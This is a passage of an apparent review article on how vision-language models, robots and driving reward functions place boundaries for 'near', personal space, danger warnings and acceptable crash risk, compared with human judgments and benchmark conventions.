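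Three positions are too few to locate a boundary. English speakers switch somewhere between 0.25 and 1.50 m, and a model that switched sharply at 0.4 m would get the same result as one that switched at 1.4 m. The number of usable images is another weakness, because the researchers counted only images whose colour and shape the model had named correctly. This left Gemma 3 4B with 12 of 60 in both Japanese and Chinese. They also used only one prompt, and its English version lists "This" before "That", so a model that tends to pick the first option would produce the same flat curve.

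A model that cannot judge distance from a picture would also produce a mismatch, through an error of perception. Nobody tested for this by asking the models how far away the disk was. Models that recognized more of the shapes did match people somewhat better (a correlation of −0.40 between images recognized and mismatch with people), but with 15 data points this could easily be chance. All four models are small and open, because the researchers needed raw probabilities that were unavailable from closed models such as GPT-5.2. The best models of late 2026 are far more capable and may well match people better.

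### Where "in front of" ends

By contrast, an earlier benchmark, COMFORT, has many closely spaced test cases but no human answers to compare with the models' answers. *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used it to test nine VLMs, all since superseded. In the simplest version, a red ball moves around a blue one in steps of 10°, giving 36 images. For each image, the model answers a question such as whether the red ball is in front of the blue one, and its answers give a response curve over the angle.

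To score such a curve, one needs a region of acceptability, meaning the range of positions at which the phrase applies. Lee and colleagues took theirs from geometry. For plain accuracy, "in front of" covers a half circle, up to 90° on either side of straight ahead. For a graded score, they measured how far the model's curve lay from two ideal curves. One is 1 inside the half circle and 0 outside it. The other falls smoothly with the angle θ from straight ahead:

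λ(θ) = (cos θ + 1) / 2

This gives 1 at 0°, 0.75 at 60°, 0.5 at 90° and 0 directly behind.

The choice of ideal curve can change which model looks better. On the images with two balls, LLaVA-1.5-7B was closer than GPT-4o to the smooth curve (an error of 0.21 against 0.27), but GPT-4o was closer to the half circle (0.28 against 0.34). Neither comparison shows which model was closer to people. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that human regions are neither half circles nor quarter circles, and that they vary with the person and the situation.

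The graded score also hides how steeply a model's probability of "yes" changes. Because models tend to answer "yes" too often, the researchers rescaled each model's probabilities before comparing the curves, so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1. A model whose probability of "yes" only moved between 0.70 and 0.80 would then appear to use the whole range.

COMFORT leaves out "near", which would have been harder to score in this way. The halfway point between a direction and its opposite is a natural border, but geometry doesn't determine where "near" ends, so whoever builds a system has to choose a cutoff.

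### Chosen cut-offs and missing cases

*SpatialMem* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds a three-dimensional map of a room from ordinary video and answers questions about it. It counts an object as "near" a wall, door or window if the object's closest point is less than 1.2 m away, and as "attached" if that point is less than 0.6 m away. The researchers chose these values empirically and applied them to every scene, so the cutoff for being near a door is the same for a mug as for a sofa, and the same in a small bedroom as in a large hall. People's boundary for "cup" moved when Labov asked them to imagine mashed potatoes, so it would be surprising if their boundary for "near" stayed at 1.2 m across all objects and rooms.

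The system's distances also depend on the assumption that every ceiling is 2.5 m high, because video from one camera does not show absolute size. In a room with a 3 m ceiling, the system would underestimate all distances by a sixth, so its "near" would actually extend to 1.44 m. Like the misread thermometer, this perception error would look like a shifted threshold.

Zheng and colleagues dropped every case within 0.15 m of a threshold from their tests instead of asking people to decide it, so no test question about "near" involves a distance between 1.05 and 1.35 m. People checked a sample of the remaining questions and confirmed 98.6% of it.

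*Spatial-Zero* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses similar margins in training. Its VLM learns from questions it invents about computer-generated scenes. A fixed program works out the answers from the geometry and discards ambiguous questions. For "which object is nearest?", the second-nearest object must be at least 30 cm and at least 10% further away than the nearest. Objects at 2.00 and 2.25 m fail the first condition, and objects at 4.00 and 4.35 m fail the second. For "left of", the program treats any sideways difference of less than 30 cm as ambiguous. In tabletop scenes, both 30 cm margins shrink to about 10 cm.

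Such margins are useful because a question whose answer depends on a two-centimetre error in the map does not test spatial reasoning. Three rounds of training with this method raised the average score of Qwen3.5-9B on six spatial benchmarks from 50.1 to 53.4. But Li and colleagues reward the model only for answers to clear cases, so the training does little to determine where the model puts its boundary inside the gap.

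A score on data of this kind cannot reveal a threshold shift. If a test of "near" has a cut-off at 1.2 m and no cases between 1.05 and 1.35 m, models that switch at 1.06, 1.20 and 1.34 m all score 100%. A model that switches at 0.8 m loses points on the cases between 0.8 and 1.05 m, but this shows only that it departs from the 1.2 m rule. If people also switch at 0.8 m, the model loses points for matching them. Finding a shift requires human answers and test cases throughout the range, especially in the part that these data sets leave out.

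### Teaching a robot what "near" means

When a robot has to put a mug "near" a can, its goal depends on what counts as near, and the person giving the instruction may have their own idea of that. Bobu, Paxton and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries*, proposed that the person teach the robot by labelling examples. But a robot's camera produces a cloud of thousands of points, and learning directly from such clouds takes far more labels than people want to give.

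They therefore split the learning into two steps. A small network first learns the concept in a simulator, where it can use the exact positions and sizes of the objects. This network then labels 80,000 simulated scenes, and a second network learns from them to recognize the concept in point clouds.

In one method, the robot chooses which scenes to ask about by searching for those its current network rates at 0.5. These scenes lie on the network's estimated boundary, so the method seeks out ambiguous cases instead of dropping them. The robot can also ask whether the size of the objects matters, which helps it use the right dimension.

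After 500 labels, which take an expert user about ten minutes to provide, the robot classified at least 80% of the test scenes correctly for most of the nine concepts. The test set had equal numbers of positive and negative cases.

However, these labels were simulated by a program, using a rule in which nearness declines with distance and ends at 0.3 m, so the remaining error measures disagreement with that rule. Bobu and colleagues say they still need to test concepts taught by real people. The method tolerated random mistakes in up to about 10% of the labels, but they doubt that people's mistakes are random. Their doubt seems justified, because people hesitate and disagree most near a boundary, where the robot also asks some of its questions.

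*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) reports a study in which twelve people with a technical background taught features to a robot. They dragged a simulated robot arm from a place where a feature was strong, such as close to a person, to a place where it had faded. Ten movements per feature were enough for the robot to learn it much better than chance, and the researchers found no significant difference from features taught by experts. But the researchers had told the participants what to teach. For personal distance, the target was a zone extending 0.3 m to the person's side and three times as far in front. If a participant's movements reflected a preference for more room, the difference counted as error.

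This also seems to have happened in *Extended Reality System for Robotic Learning from Human Demonstration* (2024), in which demonstrations taught a robot arm to avoid the space in front of its operator. The robot learned a wider zone than the "ground truth" formula specified, whether the demonstrations used the physical arm or a virtual one. The researchers suggest that people prefer the robot to stay further away than the formula requires. If so, this is a threshold shift in which the designer's formula is wrong, and the robot has learned the human boundary more accurately than its error score indicates.

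Nigro, O'Connell and colleagues (2024), in *An Interactive Augmented Reality Interface for Personalized Proxemics Modeling*, measured error against each person's own preference. They began with a general network, trained on 1,300 rated scenes, that predicts discomfort on a scale from 0 to 100. University students then watched a virtual robot approach on a tablet and stopped it at the most comfortable distance, and the researchers used these stops to adjust the network to each student. The average error fell from 16.4 points to 12.0 when the robot approached from random angles, but only to 13.9 when an algorithm picked the angles predicted to be most informative, apparently because the algorithm covered too few angles. Random questions had also worked well for "near" in simulations by Bobu and colleagues.

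An error of 12 points on a discomfort scale cannot be converted into centimetres, and the stopping distances are rough. The same students also stopped a physical robot, which approached at 0.33 m per second and halted about a second after the signal, so it could travel about another 33 cm. For some students, the average stopping distance differed by almost a metre between the virtual and physical robots. Nigro and colleagues could predict part of this difference, but a boundary learned from a virtual robot still needs to be checked on a physical one.

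### Too near, with arms down or stretched out

The largest recent measurement among these studies shows that a robot's arm position affects how near is too near. In *CALM* (Gao, Zhu and Zhuang, 2026), a humanoid robot 1.18 m tall walked towards each of 41 seated people, who pressed a button when it reached the limit of what they found comfortable. Each person did this eight times, with four arm positions in two rooms. On average, people stopped the robot at about 64 cm when its arms were down and about 98 cm when they were stretched forward.

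Gao and colleagues set the boundary at the distance at which only 20% of people would have stopped the robot, because many people would already be uncomfortable at the average distance. The boundary was 0.88 m with the arms down and 1.47 m with the arms fully extended. This 59 cm difference is larger than the 45 cm by which the hands moved forward, so subtracting the length of the arms would not correct for it.

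A fixed limit of 0.88 m would therefore be right for only some of the robot's poses. If the robot approached to 1.10 m with its arms out, about 36% of people would already have stopped it. Gao and colleagues calculated that it could wait at 1.47 m, lower its arms and then continue to 1.10 m, where only about 8% would object.

The answer also depends on what people are asked. Participants rated themselves slightly less comfortable in the smaller room, but the researchers detected no change in where participants stopped the robot. A robot may also need to start making way before it is close enough to bother people. In *Look Further* (2026), people judged a delivery robot's motion more favourably when it moved to the side of a residential hallway while an oncoming person was still eight metres away, although personal space extends only a few metres.

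Designers also put such distances into reward functions. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (2026) presents a reward function that penalizes a robot for discomfort, based on zones around nearby people. The penalty varies continuously, so the reward has no single cut-off for "too near". The trained robot will still keep some minimum distance, which depends on how heavily the penalty weighs against the reward for reaching its destination. Someone would have to measure that distance on the trained robot and compare it with the distance at which people press the button.

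## Danger on video: when people and models decide to warn

In a dashcam clip of an accident, the continuous dimension is the time left before the crash. A safety monitor should warn the driver at about the point when ordinary traffic becomes dangerous. *Same Clip, Different Moment* (Vasileva, 2026) compares when people and six models decide to warn. The models watch and warn but do not drive, so the study measures a concept of danger, not how much crash risk a driving agent's reward function leads it to accept.

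The six models are Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3.1-Pro, Z.AI's GLM-5.3-Flash and Nvidia's Nemotron-3.5-Super-VL. Developers have since released newer versions of some of them.

### Five seconds at a time

Vasileva used 925 real clips. Of these, 490 are dashcam recordings of accidents from the MM-AU data set. The others, 176 with a hazard and 259 without, come from *PaSBench-Video* (2026), a benchmark for safety warnings that also covers some everyday settings. Vasileva took 8,011 overlapping five-second windows from the clips. Each window consists of 31 still frames.

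For each window, the model had to decide whether to issue a warning now and rate the risk on a five-level scale from none (0) to critical (4). It had no memory of earlier windows and no information about what happened next. The prompt instructed it to warn only about a concrete, visible risk that someone could act on, and not about normal traffic alone.

Three raters answered the same questions about 820 of the windows, which came from 180 clips. They saw the same frames and followed the same rules as the models. They did not know how a clip ended, and they could not change an answer after seeing a later window of the same clip.

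Earlier annotators marked two times in each hazard clip, the onset of the hazard and the accident. In the MM-AU clips, the median gap between the two is 1.7 seconds. Vasileva used these times to line up the clips and compared the answers at fixed decision points: 2.5 seconds and 1 second before the onset, 0.5 and 1.5 seconds after it, and 0.5 seconds before the accident. The models also answered for a window ending 1.5 seconds after the accident.

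### How onset AUC scores a clip

The study's main measure, onset AUC, compares the risk rating one second before the annotated onset with the rating half a second after it. A clip scores 1 if the rating rose, 0.5 if it stayed the same and 0 if it fell. The onset AUC is the average over all clips, so a model that cannot tell the two moments apart gets about 0.5. (AUC stands for "area under the curve", a common measure of how well a score separates two groups.)

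Suppose the first rater moves from "none" to "medium" on some clip, the second gives "low" both times, and the third moves from "none" to "low". Their scores of 1, 0.5 and 1 average 0.83. If their ratings are averaged first, the mean risk rises from 0.33 to 1.33, and the clip scores 1. Averaging the ratings first removes many of the ties, which helps explain why the raters' onset AUC is 0.73 when scored individually but 0.82 when scored on their mean risk. Vasileva mainly compares the models with the 0.73, which is fairer because each model also gives a single rating.

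Onset AUC counts only the direction of the change. A move from "none" to "low" scores as much as a move from "none" to "critical", and a model that rated everything one level higher than people do would usually get the same score as them. The measure therefore shows whether the response changes around the onset, but the warning rates are needed to show where the threshold lies.

### When people warned

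On the 150 hazard clips they rated, people warned 25% of the time one second before the annotated onset, 56% of the time half a second after it, and 84% of the time half a second before the accident. They warned on 13% of the windows from clips without a hazard. If the warning rate on hazard clips rises evenly between the first two points, it reaches 50% about 0.2 seconds after the annotated onset.

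Any two raters gave the same yes-or-no answer on 82% of the windows. Part of that agreement is luck, since two people who warned at random, as often as these raters did, would still agree about half the time. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance-corrected agreement here is (0.82 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or about 0.63, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The raters shared a concept of danger but often disagreed about when to warn. One rater also distinguished moments before the onset from those after it less well than the others, with an onset AUC of 0.68 compared with 0.76 and 0.77. The human reference comes from only three unpaid volunteers, so adding a fourth could change it noticeably.

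### The annotated onset is not the human boundary

The annotation fits people much less well in individual clips than it seems to on average. Averaged over all clips, the raters' curve crosses one half almost exactly at the onset. But on 29% of the MM-AU clips they saw (35 of 120), a majority had already warned at least one second before the onset. On another 9%, no majority warned at any rated moment, even half a second before the crash.

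Some of the early warnings would have happened without a hazard. In 10% of the hazard-free clips, a majority warned at one of the two earliest windows. The excess in clips with a hazard is therefore 19 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 5 to 32. If only unanimous early warnings are counted, the rates are 14% with a hazard and 7% without, and the difference could be due to chance.

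How annotators work explains part of the mismatch. *Abductive Ego-View Accident Video Understanding for Safe Driving Perception* (2024), which introduced MM-AU, reports that five volunteers marked the start and end of each accident window and that the researchers averaged their answers. The average does not show how much the five disagreed. Vasileva adds that annotators mark an onset in hindsight, knowing that an accident follows, while a driver or a monitor has seen only the frames so far. Labels can also be slightly wrong by the annotators' own standard. A survey of road-safety data, *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), describes an MM-AU clip in which the abnormal behaviour is already obvious seven frames before the annotated start. Seven frames is about a quarter of a second at 30 frames per second, too little to account for warnings a full second early.

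Many benchmarks still treat the onset as the boundary and count any warning between the onset and the crash as timely. On such a benchmark, a model that exactly matched the majority of these raters would be marked as warning too early on 29% of the dashcam clips. A model that warned only half a second before impact would get a perfect score, although the driver would have little time to react.

### Early alarms and late silence

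The table's onset AUC uses only the 150 hazard clips that people also rated, for which the human AUC is 0.73. The other columns use all 666 hazard clips and all the hazard-free windows. The median first-warning time excludes clips on which the model never warned before the accident.

| Model | Onset AUC | First warning, seconds before accident | No warning before accident | Warnings on hazard-free windows |
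|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.60 | 3.4 | 3% | 16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.68 | 2.1 | 15% | 9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.67 | 2.0 | 15% | 7% |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 0.59 | 2.3 | 21% | 9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.56 | 3.5 | 7% | 13% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Super-VL | 0.56 | 2.3 | 52% | 4% |

All six models score below the human average. Astra and Argon are 0.06 below it, and do about as well as the lowest-scoring of the three raters. That gap is smaller than the one between that rater and the other two, so it does not clearly show that either model is worse than people in general. The other four models score below every individual rater.

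Opus and GLM warn too early. One second before the onset, Opus warned on 57% of the rated clips and GLM on 47%, compared with 25% for people. Kimi and Nemotron warn too late. Half a second before the accident, people warned on 84% of the clips, Kimi on 59% and Nemotron on 19%. Astra and Argon also warned somewhat too rarely at that point, on 69% and 66%.

Opus missed just 3% of the accidents, so it would rank first on a benchmark that counts only whether a model warned before the crash. But on more than half of the clips, it warned before most people saw a reason to. A monitor that did this would soon annoy its users, who might then ignore it.

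GLM and Nemotron also answered inconsistently. When Vasileva gave each model the same windows twice, the two sets of answers agreed with a kappa of 0.93 for Astra, but only 0.54 for GLM and 0.51 for Nemotron, which is lower than the agreement between different people. Some of the mismatch between these two models and people is therefore noise.

### Why a moved threshold does not explain the profiles

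One simple explanation would be that a model rates risk as people do but warns at a higher or lower level of risk. Only its yes-or-no answers would then differ from theirs, and a developer could correct this by changing the level at which the system warns.

Vasileva rejects this explanation because the risk ratings differ too. One second before the onset, the average rating was 1.79 for Opus and 1.58 for GLM, but 0.65 for people. Half a second before the accident, the ratings were 2.64 for people, 1.70 for Kimi and 0.65 for Nemotron. Subtracting a constant from Opus's ratings would not correct them either, because its rating for the last moment before the accident (2.67) was almost the same as people's.

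The models' ratings also rose less than people's around the onset. People's average rating rose by 0.86 levels between one second before the onset and half a second after it. The rise was 0.78 for Astra and Argon, but only 0.17 to 0.33 for the other four models. Those four models' curves are too flat in this range, in the sense used for the bath water.

Argon may be a partial exception. It warned less often than people as the accident approached, although its risk ratings were not reliably lower. A model that rated risk as people do but had a higher threshold for warning would show this pattern.

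This argument rules out a different cut-off on the risk scale, but not a delay. A model whose curve had the human shape but came two seconds later would also look flat around the onset. The windows from after the accident offer a rough check, though people did not rate them and might see little point in a warning by then. Over the full set of clips, Kimi warned on 69% of these windows, so a delay could be part of its problem. Nemotron warned on only 40%, so it often gave no warning even after the crash.

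A perception error could also explain why a model stays silent late in a video. A model that fails to detect a motorcycle crossing the road will give a low risk rating even if its concept of danger matches the human one. Asking the silent models where each road user was and how it was moving would help distinguish perception errors from differences in the concept of danger.

### Erasing the road user

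To find out what the warnings depend on, Vasileva edited 207 of the accident clips with an AI video editor. In one version, the editor erased the road user that caused the accident and filled in the background. In another, it changed only that road user's colour, to dark blue or bright yellow. The models then judged the edited clips at the same moments as in the originals.

The recoloured version is the control. Editing leaves small flaws in a video, and a model might respond to these instead of the missing motorcycle. The same editor recolours the same part of the picture and changes about as many pixels there (a median of 45%, against 44% for removal), but the road user stays in place and moves as before. The difference in warnings between the recoloured and removal versions should therefore come from whether the road user is present.

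Colouring a vehicle bright yellow doesn't seem to have made it more alarming. Just before the accident, warning rates on the recoloured clips were within three percentage points of those on unedited copies in the same video format.

A busy street contains many road users. To choose the right one, Vasileva first applied a fixed rule to the accident description and the annotated positions. A separate vision-language model, not one of the six, then identified the road user whose absence would have prevented the accident. Vasileva kept only the clips on which the rule and the model agreed.

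Half a second before the accident, removing the road user lowered the warning rate by between 16 percentage points (Nemotron) and 62 points (Astra). These figures underestimate the effect of removal because the editor sometimes failed. Two people checked a random sample of 100 clips and found that the road user was gone in 81. In the other 19, it was still visible or the editor had replaced it with something else, and the edit did not reliably change any model's warnings.

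The next table covers the 81 successful removals and shows the share of clips on which each model warned half a second before the accident.

| Model | Road user recoloured | Road user removed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93% | 31% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89% | 12% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 81% | 12% |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 64% | 12% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 79% | 38% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Super-VL | 27% | 10% |

All six models relied largely on the right feature. Nemotron gave few warnings, but most of them disappeared when the road user was no longer in the scene, so its low warning rate is not a sign that it relies on something irrelevant.

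Opus and GLM, by contrast, often kept warning after the hazard had been removed. A human observer who did not know what the editor had changed warned on six of the 81 removals. Opus warned on 25 and GLM on 31, and the observer agreed with three of Opus's warnings and two of GLM's. The editor had also accidentally erased other road users in 29 of the 81 clips, so the remaining traffic is unlikely to explain all of these warnings. Across all the edited clips that had footage from before the onset, GLM's warning rate after removal was 46.7%, the same as its rate on the original clips one second before the onset. GLM seems to have a constant background rate of warnings that has little to do with the hazard.

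A warning can still be reasonable when the editor has cleanly erased the hazard. Four of the observer's six warnings were about the car carrying the camera. In one clip, the editor had erased a car that the driver swerved to avoid, but the swerve remained, so the observer thought the driver was losing control.

The removals also help show whether Opus warns early because it notices the hazard sooner than people do. One second before the onset, its warning rate was 55% on the original clips, and removing the road user that later caused the accident lowered it by 18.5 points. Some of the early warnings therefore depended on that road user, but most probably did not, even allowing for the failed edits.

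We don't know what else Opus and GLM respond to. It might be the layout of a junction, the motion of the camera or the general look of dashcam footage. Testing each of these would require a separate paired edit.

### Perceived danger and actual danger

The raters reported how dangerous a scene looked, not how dangerous it was. Molan, McCurry and colleagues (2025), in *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale*, define perceived danger as the harm a person anticipates from a real or imagined interaction with something, and they stress that it does not align perfectly with actual danger. They developed a 12-question scale to measure the perceived danger of robots.

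One of their experiments shows that perceived danger can differ from actual risk. A four-legged robot walked towards each of 21 people twice, once at 0.5 metres per second and once at 2, and dropped a screwdriver about a metre in front of them. The researchers had set up the robot so that it could not reach the person, kept an emergency stop ready and told the participants about these precautions. People still rated the robot as more dangerous at the higher speed, 2.37 against 2.09 on a six-point scale. The difference is small, but the actual risk was close to zero at both speeds.

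On 11 of the 120 MM-AU dashcam clips, at least half of the raters gave no warning before the crash, so they did not perceive a real danger in time. A model that warned on those clips would disagree with the human reference and still be useful to the driver. Matching human judgments is a sensible target for an assistant that people have to understand and trust, but a collision warning system should also warn of dangers that people miss.

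### Danger labels from a robot's sensors

Danger labels can also come from instruments rather than people. In *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models on 34,912 camera frames from robots moving around people and obstacles. The models classified each situation as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. The correct answers came from distance and contact sensors, with different limits for each of the three data sets.

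| Data set | Unsafe | Potentially unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| HuRoN (indoor, among people) | contact, or a person closer than 0.6 m | 0.6 to 1.2 m, or a proximity alert |
| PAL Robotics (indoor) | obstacle closer than 0.35 m | 0.35 to 0.8 m |
| CrowdBot (outdoor crowds) | closer than 0.5 m | 0.5 to 1.2 m |

The models almost never recognized an unsafe frame. Farooq and colleagues tried 96 combinations of model, input and number of past frames, and the best of them found 1.06% of the unsafe frames. The highest overall accuracy was 73%, but a program that always answered "safe" would have scored 72%, because 72% of the frames were safe.

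It is less clear that the models have the wrong concept of danger. A person 0.55 m away makes the situation unsafe in HuRoN but only potentially unsafe in CrowdBot, so no single distance threshold could match both. The prompt omitted these limits and described "unsafe" as contact, a collision, extreme proximity or an unavoidable crash. Many people might not call it unsafe when someone stands half a metre from a slow robot. People also stopped an approaching humanoid at different distances depending on the position of its arms, which a fixed limit would miss.

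Misjudged distances are probably not the whole explanation. In half of the combinations, the models also received information about the robot's motion and the distance to obstacles. With the longest history, Qwen2.5-VL recognized 50% of the potentially unsafe frames when given this information and 31% without it. But no model recognized more than 1.06% of the unsafe frames in any combination, even with the distances supplied. The models may not have used the numbers, or they may apply "unsafe" only to situations closer to an actual collision.

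The models did better at warning in advance. Farooq and colleagues counted an answer of "potentially unsafe" as a warning and compared its timing with the time the robot needed to react and brake. InternVL, which gave the largest number of useful warnings, warned before 79 of the 86 unsafe events. Only 19 of these warnings came at a useful time, while 49 were too early and 11 too late. These counts use the most generous definition of a useful time, which accepts a warning up to five seconds earlier than the robot needs it.

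Here "too early" means earlier than braking requires. A person might prefer more notice than that, as people in a residential hallway did when they favoured a delivery robot that moved aside eight metres ahead. Sensor labels work well for testing actual danger, meaning whether a robot can stop before it touches something. But they don't show where people would place the boundary unless someone first checks the chosen distances against human judgments.

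### Learning risk from careful demonstrations

In *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields*, Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues (2025) took their human evidence from behaviour. They filmed a person naturally and carefully carrying objects around other objects on a table, and measured the distances the person kept. They trained a small network on seven of these videos. Because seven videos cover few objects, they also had a language model rate about 60,000 pairs of household objects from unsafe to safe.

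The method combines the two sources into a score called viability, which is high when a situation is safe:

v(d) = P(D < d | safe) × P(safe)

The first factor is the share of time a careful person kept the two objects less than d apart. The second is the language model's rating of the pair, which the researchers weaken somewhat as the distance grows. Suppose a careful person kept a cup within 20 cm of a laptop 10% of the time and within 50 cm 80% of the time, and the pair has a safety rating of 0.5. Ignoring the distance correction, multiplying the two factors gives a viability of 0.05 at 20 cm and 0.40 at 50 cm. Risk is one minus viability, so it is 0.95 at 20 cm and 0.60 at 50 cm.

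Chen and colleagues state that the absolute value of the risk has no physical meaning and that only comparisons between values are meaningful, so these numbers cannot show at what distance the cup becomes dangerous. The formula also treats every distance a person keeps as evidence about safety, although people may leave room around an object for convenience.

To test the comparisons, the researchers showed 17 people five videos in each of two scenes and asked them to rank the videos by risk. In one scene, a cup moved to shelves that held a notepad, a keyboard, stationery, a laptop or books. The risk method picked the same safest and riskiest videos as people did in both scenes. Random choices would do this once in 400 tries, but two scenes are very few, and most people already know that water can damage a laptop. ChatGPT 5 and Gemini 3, both since superseded, matched people less consistently.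 That comparison was uneven because they received only the first and last frame of each video, while the risk method used 20 frames.

More basically, rankings can't locate a category boundary, because someone who finds all five videos perfectly safe and someone who finds all five unacceptable can put them in the same order. The 17 people's rankings are therefore good evidence of which videos they found more dangerous, but no evidence of how much danger would have made them tell the robot to stop. The dashcam raters provided both kinds of evidence, since they rated the risk and decided whether to warn.

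A robot does need such a point. To plan its movements, Chen and colleagues set the limit at a viability of 0.1 and turned it into a buffer zone around each object. In 16 trials, 14 people then rated how risky the resulting paths looked. The method's paths received the best rating in 134 of 224 judgments, compared with 62 of 224 for paths that a person had steered by remote control. When the two best ratings are combined, the counts are nearly equal (196 for the method and 191 for the human operator). The method may have received more top ratings because the robot kept a wider margin than the human operator. Repeating the trials with several buffer sizes would show how wide a margin people want.

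## Danger in driving rewards: how much crash risk a reward function accepts

Reward functions for driving usually have no explicit risk limit like the one Chen and colleagues gave their robot. They add points for progress and subtract them for a crash, and the agent learns whatever driving yields the highest total. These numbers still imply a boundary between acceptable and unacceptable crash risk, which one can calculate without training an agent. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) did this in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* for reward functions published between 2017 and 2020. Their results are now dated, but the method works for any reward function.

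### The indifference point

The method compares three drives. In the first, the car arrives safely. In the second, it drives well until it crashes halfway. In the third, it stays parked. Adding up the rewards over each drive gives three totals, G(success), G(crash) and G(idle). Suppose that a car that sets out arrives with probability p and otherwise crashes. The indifference point is the p at which setting out and staying parked have the same expected total:

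G(idle) = p G(success) + (1 − p) G(crash)

If the car's probability of arriving is greater than p, driving scores better than parking. In this sense, the reward function accepts any crash risk below 1 − p. People make a similar choice when they decide whether to drive in a snowstorm.

Take a reward function that gives 0 for staying parked, 10 for arriving and −990 for crashing. Then 0 = 10p − 990(1 − p), so p = 0.99, and the reward accepts a crash on one trip in a hundred. To compare this with accident statistics, Knox and colleagues convert it into a distance:

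distance per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the number of successful trips per crash, here 99, and the 0.5 is the half trip driven before the crash. If trips are 10 km long, the reward accepts one crash per 995 km.

With the same three values and trips of 1 km, the reward function accepts one crash per 99.5 km. Fixed values for arriving and crashing limit crashes per trip, not per kilometre, so a designer who reuses them on shorter routes loosens the safety requirement.

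### Nine reward functions from 2017 to 2020

Knox and colleagues surveyed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. They examined ten in detail, mostly with help from the original researchers, and could score nine. In seven of the nine, the reward function gives a higher total reward to a drive that ends in a crash halfway than to staying parked.

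One of the seven reward functions was for a racing video game, so the standards of real roads don't apply to it. Another was for CIRL, a 2018 method for driving from camera images. CIRL's reward function gives a car travelling at 60 km/h 60 points every tenth of a second and subtracts 100 points for hitting a pedestrian, which is less than the car gains in two tenths of a second.

The two reward functions that ranked the crash below parking were for crossing an intersection with a blocked view and for LeTS-Drive, a system that drives through crowds. The table gives the totals for these four.

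| Reward function | Crash halfway | Parked | Arrival | Accepts one crash per |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeTS-Drive | −2,342 | −120 | −31 | 1.02 km |
| Intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.11 km |
| CIRL | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 | no limit |
| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 | no limit |

(For the LeTS-Drive crash, the article prints −515.71, but its formula gives about −2,342, and only that value leads to its published result.)

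For comparison, Knox and colleagues used police-reported crash rates of American drivers. Drivers aged 16 and 17 crash most often per kilometre, roughly once every 75,000 km. The researchers multiplied that rate by 37 to estimate the rate for a drunk driver of the same age, which gives roughly one crash every 2,000 km. None of the nine reward functions requires safer driving than this. The strictest, LeTS-Drive's, accepts crashes about 2,000 times as often as the estimate for the drunk teenager.

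The researchers reason that society's tolerance lies between these two, since the law lets teenagers drive but not drunk people. They rightly call these bounds very rough, because crash statistics measure how often people crash, not how much risk they would accept, and many minor collisions are never reported to the police. Driving through a crowd is also harder than ordinary driving.

The calculated distances are rough too. LeTS-Drive's reward subtracts a tenth of a point for every tenth of a second, and Knox and colleagues assumed that a parked car loses points for 120 seconds. If they had assumed 60 seconds, the same reward would accept one crash per 3.2 km, so the boundary depends on the time penalty as well as the crash penalty. But an error of this size cannot explain a 2,000-fold gap.

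### What the calculation leaves out

Designers wrote these boundaries rather than having a system learn them from examples, and they probably did not intend them to express how much risk is acceptable. All eight research teams that told Knox and colleagues how they chose their rewards had adjusted them by trial and error until the agent drove satisfactorily. This process can produce good driving in one simulator with one learning algorithm and still leave the crash penalty far too small.

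The study also did not measure how often the trained agents crashed. The indifference point only compares risky driving with parking, and a trained agent may be able to score better than either by driving well. Under CIRL's reward, an agent that crashes halfway loses more than half of the points for a full trip, so it will score higher if it can avoid the crash while losing few points. The low indifference point matters more when the car cannot drive safely, for instance in fog, and should stay where it is.

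### Would a heavy penalty stop the car from ever driving?

With 10 points for arriving and 10 km trips, a crash would have to score about −75,000 for driving to beat parking only at the sober teenager's 75,000 km per crash or better. But a beginner crashes on most trips, so a learner with this reward would soon discover that parking gives the best total, and it would never get enough practice to drive well.

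Knox and colleagues agree that this can happen, but they don't think it justifies a lenient reward. Designers can start with an agent that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small crash penalty and raise it to its proper value as the agent improves. A permanently small penalty works poorly because the size that discourages crashes without discouraging driving depends on the agent's current skill. In their view, the reward defines the task and shouldn't depend on how good the learner is. They did not test the gradual penalty, though, and left it to future work to show that agents can learn from a reward with human-level risk tolerance.

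The objection still influences reward design. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated driver with a deliberately simple reward. The agent gets up to 100 points for completing its route, and a collision subtracts 1 point and ends the drive. They kept the penalty small so that, early in training, it would not discourage the agent from starting to drive. A car that crashes halfway scores about 49. If parking carries no penalty of its own, a parked car scores 0, and the reward would fail the first test of Knox and colleagues.

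Even so, the agent drove much better than earlier ones. It scored 64 on a benchmark whose score falls with every infraction, 42 points more than Roach, a popular earlier system. Losing the rest of the route seems to have deterred crashes more than the one-point penalty did. But that deterrent weakens as the car approaches its destination. A crash reduces the reward by 51 points halfway along the route, 11 points after 90% of it and only 2 points after 99%.

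When Jaeger and colleagues trained an agent with Roach's more complicated reward and larger batches of data, it also got stuck standing still on many routes. They attribute this to the points that a stationary car collects for good position and orientation, so it is not evidence that heavy crash penalties stop agents from driving.

### Penalties in recent rewards

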